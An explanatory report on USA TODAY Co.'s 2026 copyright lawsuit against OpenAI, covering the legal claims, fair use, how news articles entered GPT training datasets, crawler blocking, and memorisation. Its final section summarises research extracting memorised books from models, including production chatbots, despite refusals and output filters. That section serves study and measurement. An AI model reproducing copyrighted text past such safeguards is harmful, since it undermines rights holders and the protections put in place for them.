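# USA TODAY Co.'s October 2026 copyright lawsuit against OpenAI

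## The lawsuit, the companies and the law behind it

*USA Today Co., Inc. v. OpenAI Foundation* is a copyright lawsuit in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, in Manhattan. USA TODAY Co., the newspaper publisher called Gannett until November 2025, filed it with 13 affiliated companies on October 8, 2026. The publishers accuse OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, of copying their articles without permission or payment, both to build the AI models that run ChatGPT and to answer users' questions. OpenAI has defended itself against earlier newspaper lawsuits by claiming fair use, a doctrine of US law that permits some copying without a licence. No court has ruled on any part of the new case yet.

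USA TODAY Co. sued nearly three years after The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in December 2023 and was followed by other news organisations. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in the Associated Press article *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, explained that the two sides disagree over whether chatbots compete unfairly with newspapers by drawing away their readers without doing the work of gathering news. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, lists The Seattle Times and Newsday among the other publishers that have sued OpenAI recently. All of them make much the same charge, that OpenAI "made free use of content it should have paid for", as the opening summary of Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI* puts it.

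### What the publishers filed

A federal lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe the defendant did, which laws it broke and what they want the court to order. Its claims are allegations until the defendant admits them or the plaintiffs prove them. This complaint is 79 pages long and is filed under docket number 1:26-cv-08892, according to PayAuthors' *USA Today and 13 other Gannett newspaper companies sue OpenAI* (2026), an entry in a running index of AI copyright filings. The law firm Rothwell Figg represents the plaintiffs.

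Besides USA TODAY, the newspapers in the case include the Detroit Free Press, the Des Moines Register, the Arizona Republic in Phoenix, the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, the Indianapolis Star, the Tennessean in Nashville and the Courier Journal in Louisville. *USA Today network, including Courier Journal, sue OpenAI* (Goodman and Sonka, 2026), a Kentucky Public Radio report, puts the total at 19 publications. One company can publish several newspapers, so 14 plaintiffs can sue over 19 of them.

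The publishers allege that OpenAI copied their articles while building its models and still copies them when people use ChatGPT. They claim that OpenAI took in "hundreds of thousands" of their articles while building the models, according to Editor & Publisher's *USA TODAY becomes the latest publisher to sue OpenAI* (2026). According to PayAuthors' summary, the complaint alleges that 83,266 entries from usatoday.com were in WebText, which OpenAI assembled from pages linked on Reddit and used to train GPT-2. The publishers' articles allegedly reached GPT-3 and later models through WebText2, a larger successor to WebText, and Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of copied web pages. An exhibit to the complaint contains answers in which, the publishers say, GPT-5.6, a 2026 OpenAI model, retrieved and reproduced articles from the Indianapolis Star, the Detroit Free Press, the Tennessean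 and other papers. They also allege that OpenAI trained its models to summarise articles instead of linking to them.

The publishers cite as evidence a statement to Britain's House of Lords, which they attribute to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". They can present it as an admission that OpenAI needed their kind of work and knew that it was under copyright, but OpenAI can also use it to argue that the law should allow the copying.

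The publishers make three legal claims based on these facts. The simplest is copyright infringement. To win, a publisher has to show that it owns a valid copyright in an article and that OpenAI copied protected parts of the article. The publisher does not have to show that OpenAI meant to break the law, though proof that the copying was wilful can raise the damages.

A defendant is liable for vicarious infringement if it had the right and ability to supervise another party's infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. The claim is useful against a group of related companies, since one company may have done the copying while another controlled it and took the revenue.

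The remaining claim rests on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which forbids certain removals of copyright management information, meaning the title, byline, copyright notice and terms of use that accompany a work. The statute sets separate damages for these removals.

The publishers are seeking more than $250 million in damages, according to Editor & Publisher. They also want a jury trial and a court order requiring OpenAI to destroy every GPT model it trained on their articles.

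Microsoft is not a defendant in this lawsuit, though it is in several related cases, including one brought by the same lawyers. *Newspapers Seek $10B in Latest OpenAI Copyright Suit, Its 18th* (Gennaro) describes that complaint, which Rothwell Figg filed against both OpenAI and Microsoft for nine regional publishers, among them the owner of the Los Angeles Daily News and the Orange County Register. In the USA TODAY complaint, the publishers cite a Microsoft executive's internal description of OpenAI's conduct.

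### The two companies

USA TODAY Co. is the largest newspaper chain in the United States. Frank Gannett and his partners started the business in 1906 with a newspaper in Elmira, New York, and it grew for most of the century by buying local dailies. It launched USA TODAY as a national paper in 1982. In 2019 the owner of the rival chain GateHouse bought the company, then called Gannett, and took its name, combining most of the two companies' newspapers. Today the group has USA TODAY and more than 200 local outlets. The 19 newspapers in the lawsuit are a small part of its titles, though they include many of its big-city papers.

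The company's complaint against OpenAI is about the use of its journalism without permission or payment. It does have a licensing agreement with Perplexity, whose AI search engine competes with ChatGPT, as the Columbia Journalism Review has reported.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco and released ChatGPT in November 2022. It says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity (OpenAI, 2026). The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now controls a large commercial business and is the defendant named in the title of the case. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week, according to *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company's page of arguments and court filings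 in the Times case. OpenAI has partnerships with news organisations, including Axios, Condé Nast, Hearst and News Corp.

### How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when PayAuthors published its entry on October 17, but no response was due yet. Under the federal rules, a defendant ordinarily has 21 days to respond after formally receiving the complaint. If it agrees to waive formal delivery, it has 60 days from the date the plaintiff requested the waiver. Because the suit was filed on October 8, the 60-day deadline would be December 7 at the earliest, and courts often grant more time.

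OpenAI will probably rely on the arguments it has made against the Times for almost three years. It describes its models as "trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use". OpenAI argues that training is an analytical use, in which the model extracts patterns from text to make new things, and that the result does not replace the original works or harm their markets. It also argues that facts and knowledge belong to everyone. The company points to medical research, education and small businesses as beneficiaries, and accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday".

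Much of this would apply unchanged to USA TODAY Co., since the two cases concern the same kind of material and overlapping training data, but a few parts would not. OpenAI stresses that the Times's business is healthier than ever, while acknowledging financial trouble elsewhere in the news industry that it says predates ChatGPT. A chain of local newspapers is closer to those troubled publishers than to the Times. OpenAI also accuses the Times of manipulating its prompts, the instructions typed into ChatGPT, to force the model to repeat articles. Whether it can make the same accusation about the new exhibit depends on what the publishers typed and whether ChatGPT found the articles on the web or reproduced them from its training.

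The phrase "publicly available" describes only whether people can access an article. An article that anyone can open in a browser is still under copyright, and publishing it online does not by itself permit others to copy it. OpenAI therefore needs fair use, or another legal ground such as a licence, to copy articles whether or not they are behind a paywall.

### What copyright protects in a news article

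Copyright protects the way a writer expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. If a reporter in Des Moines finds out that a hospital will close and writes an article about it, chatbots and other newspapers may tell people that the hospital will close, when, and why, even if the reporter spent three months getting the story. They may not freely copy the reporter's wording or the original choices in how the article selects and arranges its material.

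The Supreme Court drew this line in 1985, in a dispute between a publisher and The Nation magazine. In 1979 The Nation had obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and run an article that quoted about 300 words from them. The Court decided that the magazine could report the facts in the manuscript, but that fair use did not cover copying Ford's own words. Even so short a quotation was not fair use, because the words were among the most valuable in the book and The Nation had published them before the authorised extracts appeared.

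A ChatGPT answer that repeats four paragraphs of an article raises an infringement question, but one that gives the same facts in new sentences may copy nothing that copyright protects, even if the newspaper loses readers as a result. Close paraphrase falls between these cases, so judges have to compare the two texts.

When an employee writes an article as part of the job, US law treats the employer as its author, which is why companies brought this suit and not reporters. Newspapers also print much material they do not own, such as news agency stories and work by freelancers who kept their rights. The publishers can sue only over articles whose copyright they hold, and for US works they generally have to register the copyright first.

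A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute copies and make new works based on it. Making a copy on a computer counts as reproduction even if nobody reads it. The publishers can therefore object to training itself, regardless of ChatGPT's later output, which is why OpenAI relies so heavily on fair use. Fair use excuses some copying of protected expression, but the defendant has to prove that it applies.

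Congress gave the courts four factors to consider, which Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (2026) and OpenAI's own page set out in nearly the same terms:

- The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether it was commercial, and whether it was "transformative", meaning that it added something new with a different purpose from the original.
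- The nature of the copyrighted work. Factual writing gets weaker protection than fiction or poetry, which helps anyone who copies news.
- The amount of the work that the defendant used, and how important that portion was. Copying a whole article counts against the copier, though less so where the purpose required all of it.
- The effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value. This takes in lost readers and sales, and in some circumstances lost licence fees.

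Courts weigh the fair use factors together in light of the purposes of copyright, as Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) notes, so a strong showing on one can outweigh weaker showings on the others. Two judges can therefore reach different outcomes even if they agree on every fact.

### Training on articles and looking them up

The publishers' two periods of alleged copying correspond to two different technical processes. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The developer gathers a very large collection of text, and software breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Given "the city council voted to approve the", it might assign a high probability to "budget" and a low one to "giraffe". The software compares the prediction with the actual next token and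 slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token a little more likely. It repeats this across the whole collection.

Training produces a set of parameters, not a stored collection of articles. For most articles, nobody could recover the text from the parameters. But a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text from the parameters alone, which researchers call memorisation. How often this happens with newspaper articles is one of the factual questions in the litigation.

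Retrieval happens later, when a user asks a question that requires it. A model that finished pretraining in the spring has no information about a school board meeting in October, so ChatGPT sends a query to a search system, which finds relevant web pages. The system places text from those pages alongside the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. Engineers also call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It can use an article even if the developer never trained a model on it.

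The difference affects almost every part of the case. Evidence about pretraining is in OpenAI's old datasets and records, while evidence about retrieval is on the screen and in conversation logs. For fair use, OpenAI can describe pretraining as extracting patterns from billions of pages, with no single article mattering much. Retrieval uses a particular article when a reader wants its contents, so the publishers can argue more directly that the answer replaces a visit to their website. That argument is weaker if the answer conveys only facts.

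OpenAI itself treats search and training as separate uses. Website owners can tell its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, whether they allow each use. OpenAI cites these controls as evidence of good faith. But it introduced the training control in August 2023, after some of the copying that the publishers describe. GPT-3, for example, dates from 2020.

### From complaint to trial

OpenAI can now answer the complaint, admitting or denying each allegation, or ask the judge to dismiss some or all of it. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they plausibly describe a violation of the law, so a ruling for either side wouldn't establish what OpenAI did. OpenAI could argue that some claims are too late, because copyright claims must be brought within three years and some of the alleged copying is older than that. It raised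 this defence in the Times case, and in April 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the older infringement claims on that ground, partly because the three years may start only when a publisher discovers the copying or should have discovered it.

Claims that survive go into discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and data and let its witnesses be questioned under oath. In AI cases this is slow and bitter. OpenAI fought a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations before complying with an order to provide them with personal details removed or masked. In July 2026 the Times and other news organisations asked the judge to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of hiding evidence about its training data and logs, O'Brien and Noveck reported. OpenAI denies an earlier accusation by the Times that it destroyed data.

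After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge can grant it only if there is no real dispute over the material facts. Courts often decide fair use this way because, once the facts are settled, the remaining question is largely one of law. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the earlier publisher cases had reached this stage and were awaiting a ruling in early November 2026. The Times took nearly three years to get there. USA TODAY Co. may get there sooner because it filed in the same court, where the judge in charge of those cases already knows the arguments.

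If the judge finds a real dispute over the facts, such as how much newspaper traffic ChatGPT has displaced, a jury hears the evidence and decides. The loser can appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The parties can also settle at any stage. Tobitt reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 by signing an agreement with the company.

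## How newspaper articles get into training data

The complaint's allegation about pretraining concerns copying inside OpenAI, some of it nearly ten years ago. Outsiders know fairly well how OpenAI gathered text for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because its researchers described the process in papers from 2019 and 2020, but outsiders know almost nothing comparable about the models that run ChatGPT today.

### From the website to the model

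Suppose the Detroit Free Press put an article about a burst water main on its website in March 2017. When a reader opens the article, the newspaper's server sends a copy of the page to the reader's browser. A crawler makes the same kind of request, but it saves the page to disk, which creates the first copy that matters to the lawsuit, and then moves on to the next address on its list.

Who copied an article depends on how it reached the training data. OpenAI's researchers collected WebText themselves, so OpenAI made that copy. Common Crawl fills its archive using its own crawler, CCBot, so Common Crawl made one copy and OpenAI made another when it downloaded the archive. The plaintiffs in *Seattle Times v. OpenAI* (2026), a separate lawsuit, cover both routes by accusing the defendants of scraping their websites "or having other parties scrape" them.

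Most of a saved web page is material that model builders don't need, such as menus, adverts, links to other stories and layout code. A program called a content extractor finds the main text and writes it to a new file, which makes another copy of the article. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, reports using two extractors, Dragnet and Newspaper. Bylines and copyright notices can disappear at this step, which is why the publishers also sued under the DMCA.

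Filtering comes next. OpenAI never released all of WebText, but other researchers built an imitation of it, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021) describes how. They collected links from Reddit, downloaded the pages, extracted the text, and removed pages that were not in English or had fewer than 128 tokens. They also removed near-duplicates, which they identified by how many short sequences the documents shared.

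Removing duplicates matters more for a newspaper chain than for a single paper. USA TODAY Co.'s newspapers often run each other's stories, and all of them run stories from news agencies. If the water main article appeared on three of the company's websites, the filter might keep only one version. A newspaper could then fail to find its own copy in a dataset that contained the same words under a sister paper's web address. Developers usually save the text that passes the filters to disk as the assembled dataset, which creates another copy.

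Software then divides the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens. Its designers started with the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merged sequences that often occur together, so a common word usually becomes one token and an unusual surname becomes several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), another OpenAI paper, describes the tokenizer as reversible, meaning that a program can turn the numbers back into the exact text. A tokenized article is therefore still a copy of the text, in a different encoding.

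Finally, the training software loads the tokens into the processors' memory. GPT-3 processed sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, so a short article shared a sequence with other documents, with a marker at the end of each. Every pass through the article makes new temporary copies in memory, and their legal status is less clear than that of files on disk. In 2008 the Second Circuit decided that video data held in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds did not last long enough to count as a copy. The publishers hardly need to rely on the temporary copies, though, because OpenAI had to save the articles before training on them.

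### WebText, WebText2 and Common Crawl

Radford and colleagues first considered training GPT-2 on Common Crawl, which was far larger than any dataset then in use. But they found, as earlier researchers had, that many of its pages were close to unintelligible. Paying people to filter the web would have cost too much, so they relied on Reddit votes instead. They collected every outgoing link on Reddit that had received at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. After they extracted and cleaned the text from these 45 million links and removed duplicates, the resulting dataset, WebText, contained slightly more than 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They included no links from after December 2017 and removed all Wikipedia pages.

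The Free Press article could get into WebText only if somebody had posted it on Reddit and a few people had upvoted it. That rule favours stories with a national audience, but local news can also qualify because people post local articles in Reddit's forums for most large American cities.

WebText2 followed in time for GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues added links from January to October 2018 under the same 3-karma rule, which brought the collection to 20.3 million documents, 96 gigabytes and 22.9 billion tokens. Ten more months of links seem too few to explain why the collection more than doubled. Radford and colleagues call the version of WebText they used preliminary, so part of the growth may come from older links that it left out. An average WebText2 document has about 800 words, the length of an ordinary news article.

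For GPT-3, OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and filtered it heavily. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that filtering reduced monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019 from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to distinguish text in WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The classifier gave each Common Crawl page a score, *s*, between 0 and 1, with higher scores for pages that looked more like those collections. The researchers then kept each page with probability (2 − *s*)⁻⁹. They always kept a page with a score of 1, but the chance fell to about 42 percent at 0.9, under 3 percent at 0.5, and about 1 in 500 at 0.

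WebText influenced GPT-3 both as the core of WebText2 and as an example of good text for filtering Common Crawl. The filter probably favored newspaper articles because WebText contained many of them, although Brown and colleagues give no figures by type of page. They also removed near-duplicates within each dataset and deleted Common Crawl documents that closely matched those in WebText.

Nor did they draw on the collections in proportion to size. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in total, in this mixture:

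| Collection, most repeated first | Share of training | Size in tokens | Average passes, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| First book collection (Books1) | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Common Crawl after filtering | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| Second book collection (Books2) | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |

The last column should equal a collection's share of training times 300 billion, divided by the collection's size. For Common Crawl, 60 percent of 300 billion is 180 billion, and dividing by 410 billion gives 0.44, which matches the table. For WebText2, 22 percent of 300 billion is 66 billion, and dividing by 19 billion gives about 3.5, but the table lists 2.9. Dividing by the 22.9 billion tokens that Kaplan and colleagues report does give 2.9, so the table's size and last-column figures for WebText2 probably come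 from different counts of the same collection. On either count, GPT-3 was trained on an average WebText2 document about three times.

The training software went through a whole collection before starting on it again, so an average of 2.9 passes means GPT-3 was trained on every WebText2 document at least twice and on about 90% of them a third time. An article that was only in Common Crawl had less than a 50% chance of being used. OpenAI could have stored such an article, and so copied it, without training GPT-3 on it.

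WebText2 made up less than 4 percent of the available tokens but 22 percent of the training mix. Brown and colleagues say they accepted a little overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, "in exchange for higher quality training data". The publishers can present this as OpenAI's own judgement that such text was worth more than the rest of the web, but the judgement covered everything that Reddit users had liked, and newspapers were only part of that.

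### What the 83,266 entries show

OpenAI did not publish WebText, but it did publish a list of the 1,000 web domains that appear in it most often, with a count for each. The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet cited OpenAI's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in their earlier lawsuits. Nieman Lab (2024) then looked through the account and found an upload indicating that pages from all three outlets were in WebText. PayAuthors does not give the origin of the figure of 83,266 entries for usatoday.com, but it most likely comes from the domain list, which contains counts of this kind.

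The count of 83,266 entries for usatoday.com is believable. In its 2023 complaint, The New York Times counted 333,160 entries for its own domain, four times as many, and ranked it fifth among domains. If each entry is a finished document, usatoday.com supplied about 1 percent of WebText's 8 million documents. If the entries are links from before the cleaning, it supplied about 0.2 percent of 45 million links, and fewer than 83,266 of its pages may have reached the model.

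Outsiders can test this because OpenAI released 250,000 documents from the part of WebText that it had held back for testing. If they are a fair sample, about 460 to 2,600 of them should come from usatoday.com, depending on what an entry is. The publishers could search the sample for the text of their articles. A match would identify a particular article, which a domain count cannot do.

A count by domain shows that OpenAI collected many pages from USA TODAY's site, which would make it hard for OpenAI to deny copying from the newspaper altogether. But the publishers have to prove infringement of particular articles, and the count doesn't identify any. It can include photo galleries, sports pages and news agency stories that USA TODAY Co. doesn't own. It also doesn't show whether the extractor captured the whole article or whether the publisher had registered the copyright.

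The list of WebText's top 1,000 domains does not cover the local papers. The Free Press, the Arizona Republic and the others have their own domains, and a local paper could have thousands of pages in WebText without making the list. For these newspapers, the complaint cites WebText2 and Common Crawl. A publisher can search Common Crawl's index to find out whether CCBot saved a certain page in a certain month. A match would not prove that OpenAI used the page, because OpenAI's filters discarded almost all of the archive.

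USA TODAY articles made up a tiny share of GPT-3's training data. If all 83,266 entries were documents of average length and were included in WebText2, they would make up about 0.4 percent of that collection and, after the weighting, about 0.09 percent of all the training data. OpenAI can use such figures to argue that no single publisher mattered much, but they do little to rebut the claim of copying, which concerns each article regardless of its share of the data.

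The age of these datasets is a bigger problem for the publishers. WebText stops in 2017, WebText2 in October 2018 and the Common Crawl files for GPT-3 in 2019. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report gave no details of how OpenAI built the dataset, and OpenAI has published nothing like the GPT-3 table for its later models. An article from 2022 therefore cannot be in any collection that OpenAI has described in detail. Because of this gap, The Seattle Times makes its claims about datasets "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff has reason to think are true but cannot yet prove. It bases these claims partly on the methods that other publishers have accused OpenAI and Microsoft of using. For GPT-5.6, the model in the USA TODAY complaint's exhibit, the proof would have to come from OpenAI's internal records in discovery.

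### How OpenAI defends its collection methods

OpenAI defended its data collection in a brief of October 23, 2026, in the cases brought by The New York Times and four other news plaintiffs. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) lists the main points of that defense. OpenAI states that the Common Crawl data it used were subject to Common Crawl's own robots.txt policy, that it applied a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, and that it did not bypass paywalls. It also denies giving GPT-3 extra training on the New York Times Annotated Corpus, a research collection of the newspaper's articles.

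A robots.txt file lists the crawlers a website wants to keep out and the pages they should avoid. If a publisher had blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, in that file and CCBot had complied, the publisher's pages would not have reached OpenAI through Common Crawl's archive. But in 2017 few newspapers had any reason to think about CCBot, because Common Crawl was a nonprofit that mostly served researchers. This does not explain how OpenAI treated robots.txt files when its own researchers collected WebText.

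How much the blocklist helps OpenAI depends on when the company started using it and which domains were on it. If the Times's count is right, no such filter kept the Times out of WebText. A list of the news plaintiffs' domains may not have included the 19 newspapers in the new case. The blocklist could also help the publishers, who can argue that OpenAI could recognise their articles and leave them out whenever it chose.

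The two sides disagree about paywalls. The Seattle Times accuses the defendants of bypassing them. Richner Communications (2026), the lead plaintiff in a suit over nearly 400 local and regional newspaper outlets, alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft "secretly crawled" content behind paywalls and copied it to their own servers. Part of the disagreement may be about what bypassing means. Many newspaper paywalls send the full article to the browser and then hide it with a script. Others allow each visitor a few free articles, counted with a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser. In both cases, a simple crawler that runs no scripts and keeps no cookies can receive the whole article without breaking into anything. OpenAI could describe this as reading what the server sent, while a publisher could call it evasion. The question hardly applies to USA TODAY's entries in WebText, because the paper's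 website had no paywall at the time.

### Whether an open page gives permission

The news plaintiffs filed their own brief the same day, denying that they ever gave OpenAI an implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). An implied licence is permission that a court infers from a copyright owner's conduct, without an explicit statement from the owner. The argument for an implied licence on the web is that a publisher puts its pages where anyone can fetch them, knows that crawlers copy pages all the time, and wants them to because search engines bring readers. Since the publisher could turn a crawler away with two lines in a robots.txt file, the argument goes, the crawler's operator may reasonably conclude from their absence that the publisher doesn't mind.

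A Nevada court accepted a similar argument in 2006, in a writer's lawsuit against Google for showing stored copies of web pages that contained the writer's work. The judge found an implied licence because the writer knew that a standard tag would stop Google from showing the copies and chose not to use it. That decision depended on the writer knowing about the specific use. A Free Press editor in 2017 could not have known that OpenAI would train a language model on the paper's articles, so it is hard to see how the paper's silence could amount to consent.

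A decision from the Manhattan court itself is closer to the present case. In 2012 the Associated Press sued Meltwater, a service that copied extracts from news articles for paying clients. Meltwater argued that websites carrying AP stories had given it an implied licence by not using robots.txt to keep it out. The judge rejected this argument in 2013, partly because accepting it would have made copyright owners responsible for preventing the copying. Another trial judge does not have to follow the decision, but it gives the publishers a strong precedent.

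They say copyright is not an "opt out" regime, meaning the owner need not do anything to keep the right. OpenAI took an opt-out approach early on. Its page of GPT-2 data gave an email address where anyone who thought their work was in WebText could ask the company to remove it. To use it, a newspaper would have had to learn that WebText existed and contained its articles. GPT-2 had already finished training, so removal would have come too late to affect it.

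The publishers add that they did object, through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. Newspapers had terms of use long before GPT-2, but they could not block OpenAI's training crawler by name before August 7, 2023, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*. The lawsuits began that December. For recent models, these objections make an implied licence very difficult to argue. For GPT-3, the publishers have to rely on their terms of use and on the principle that they did not have to object at all.

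### How USA TODAY Co. blocks AI crawlers

Robots.txt is a request, and a crawler's operator can ignore it. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reported that 30 percent of AI scraping in the last quarter of 2025 violated explicit robots.txt instructions, according to TollBit, a company that tracks AI bots for publishers. Publishers can enforce a block by having their servers identify a crawler and refuse to send it the page.

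USA TODAY Co., then called Gannett, turned to blocking technology in 2025. In Gannett's *TDAY Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Mike Reed described this as a new approach and told investors that the company was blocking more than 99 percent of verified AI bots, apart from Google's, that tried to scrape its content without a licence. In September 2025 alone it had blocked 75 million bots, about 70 million of them from OpenAI. Almost all of OpenAI's attempts, 69.9 million, targeted local content rather than national titles, according to PPC Land's *Gannett reports third quarter results, announces Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025). MarketBeat reported that Reed extended the 99 percent claim to unverified bots in February 2026.

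These figures come from USA TODAY Co. itself. Seventy million in a month is more than 2 million a day, so the 70 million must be requests, not separate programs or articles, and a crawler may request the same page many times. OpenAI also uses different crawlers for training, for its search index and for fetching a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it, and Reed did not divide the total among them. The figures suggest that OpenAI wanted local news badly in 2025, which fits the publishers' account of its value. But the figures cover only requests that USA TODAY Co. refused, so they cannot show what was in OpenAI's training data.

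If USA TODAY Co. began serious blocking only in 2025, the timing could help OpenAI a little, because OpenAI can ask why the company left its websites open for two years after the training control appeared. The company can reply that it had no duty to block anyone.

USA TODAY Co. makes an exception for Google's crawler because it depends on Google. Reed said that Google did not let publishers stay in ordinary search results while keeping their pages out of its AI products, so the newspapers would lose their search traffic if they blocked the crawler. Blocking other crawlers has become normal among news websites. A study by the marketing firm BuzzStream, reported by Search Engine Journal, found that 75 percent of the news websites it examined blocked CCBot in their robots.txt files and 62 percent blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Fewer blocked the crawlers that fetch pages for ChatGPT's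 answers, with 49 percent blocking its search crawler and 40 percent blocking the one that acts on a user's request.

Blocking a crawler does not remove the pages it has already saved. USA Today was among 20 publishers that had opted out of Common Crawl by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). The News/Media Alliance, a trade group for newspapers and magazines, wrote to Common Crawl that month, urging it to honour publishers' requests to delete their pages already in its archive. Even complete deletion would not remove the copies that AI companies had already downloaded.

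Publishers may also lose readers by blocking AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared changes in traffic at publishers that blocked the crawlers with changes at publishers that did not, and found that blocking reduced large publishers' traffic. If the same is true of USA TODAY Co., adding two lines to a robots.txt file is not the easy, harmless remedy that the implied licence argument relies on.

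## How a trained model can repeat articles word for word

ChatGPT generates text from the model's parameters, so it would run as before if OpenAI deleted every copy of the Free Press's water main article. Without searching the web, it could reproduce the article word for word only if the model had memorised it. The complaint's GPT-5.6 examples seem to come from retrieval, so the best evidence about memorisation comes from academic experiments and the five news plaintiffs' cases.

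### Why some passages survive training

A model can get better at predicting the next token by learning general patterns, such as the fact that city councils approve budgets, or by learning a specific sequence of words. An article that appears once among 300 billion tokens changes the parameters only slightly, and later training on other text mostly undoes those changes. But when the same paragraph appears hundreds of times, the changes reinforce each other until the model gives nearly all the probability to the original next word at every step.

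A chatbot writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text so far and predicting the next one. The chance that it reproduces a passage exactly is therefore the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token, so it is unlikely to recite a long passage unless it is almost certain of every token. If it gives each correct token in a 50-token passage (about 37 words) a probability of 99 percent, it will reproduce the whole passage about 61 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token, the figure drops to about 0.5 percent, and at 50 percent it is roughly one in a quadrillion.

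Models are disproportionately likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. The same year, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured the effects of model size and prompt length, using a test set that deliberately included many repeated passages. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model could complete. For a model with 6 billion parameters, the share rose from 33 percent given the preceding 50 tokens to 65 percent given the preceding 450. A longer prompt narrows down which text the model is continuing.

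GPT-3 trained on the average WebText2 document about three times, which is little repetition compared with news text that recurs hundreds of times across the web. That text is mostly agency copy, official statements and quotations, and USA TODAY Co. owns the copyright in very little of it. Because repetition makes word-for-word copying more likely, the company's own articles that a model is most likely to reproduce are investigations and columns that many other websites quoted at length.

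### Measuring the chance of recitation

Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a word-for-word copy once and a paraphrase the next time. If each attempt reproduces a passage with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the probability *p* of reproducing an article on a single attempt is 0.001, the chance of at least one reproduction in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The chance is about 1 percent with ten attempts and about 95 percent with 3,000. Readers can learn little from a report that a model "can" reproduce an article unless they know how many attempts were made.

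A *p* of 0.001 for a 50-token passage means that the model gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 87 percent. A model that had not been trained on an original passage of that length would have practically no chance of producing it, so a *p* of 0.001 is strong evidence that the parameters hold the passage. Stock phrases are an exception, because a model can predict a line crediting the Associated Press without having memorised any one article. The publishers can emphasise that the text is in the model, while OpenAI can emphasise that an ordinary user would almost never see it.

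### What researchers have extracted

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) traces research on extracting training text back to Carlini and colleagues in 2021. They studied GPT-2, which was trained on WebText, and confirmed 604 memorised passages. The largest category was news, with 109 passages.

More recent work has concentrated on books. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 50 books. Having the parameters let them calculate *p* directly instead of prompting repeatedly. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. Most models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost entirely. It had at least a 50 percent chance of producing the next 50 tokens for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. The figure was only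 4.4 percent for an earlier Llama model of similar size, so size cannot explain the difference. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 0.13 percent on *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta.

Commercial models are harder to study because companies train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text and also filter their output. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) covers four of them, all released in the first half of 2025. The researchers measured how much of a book each model reproduced in long, nearly verbatim passages, ignoring short matches that could be coincidence. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4 percent before it refused to continue.

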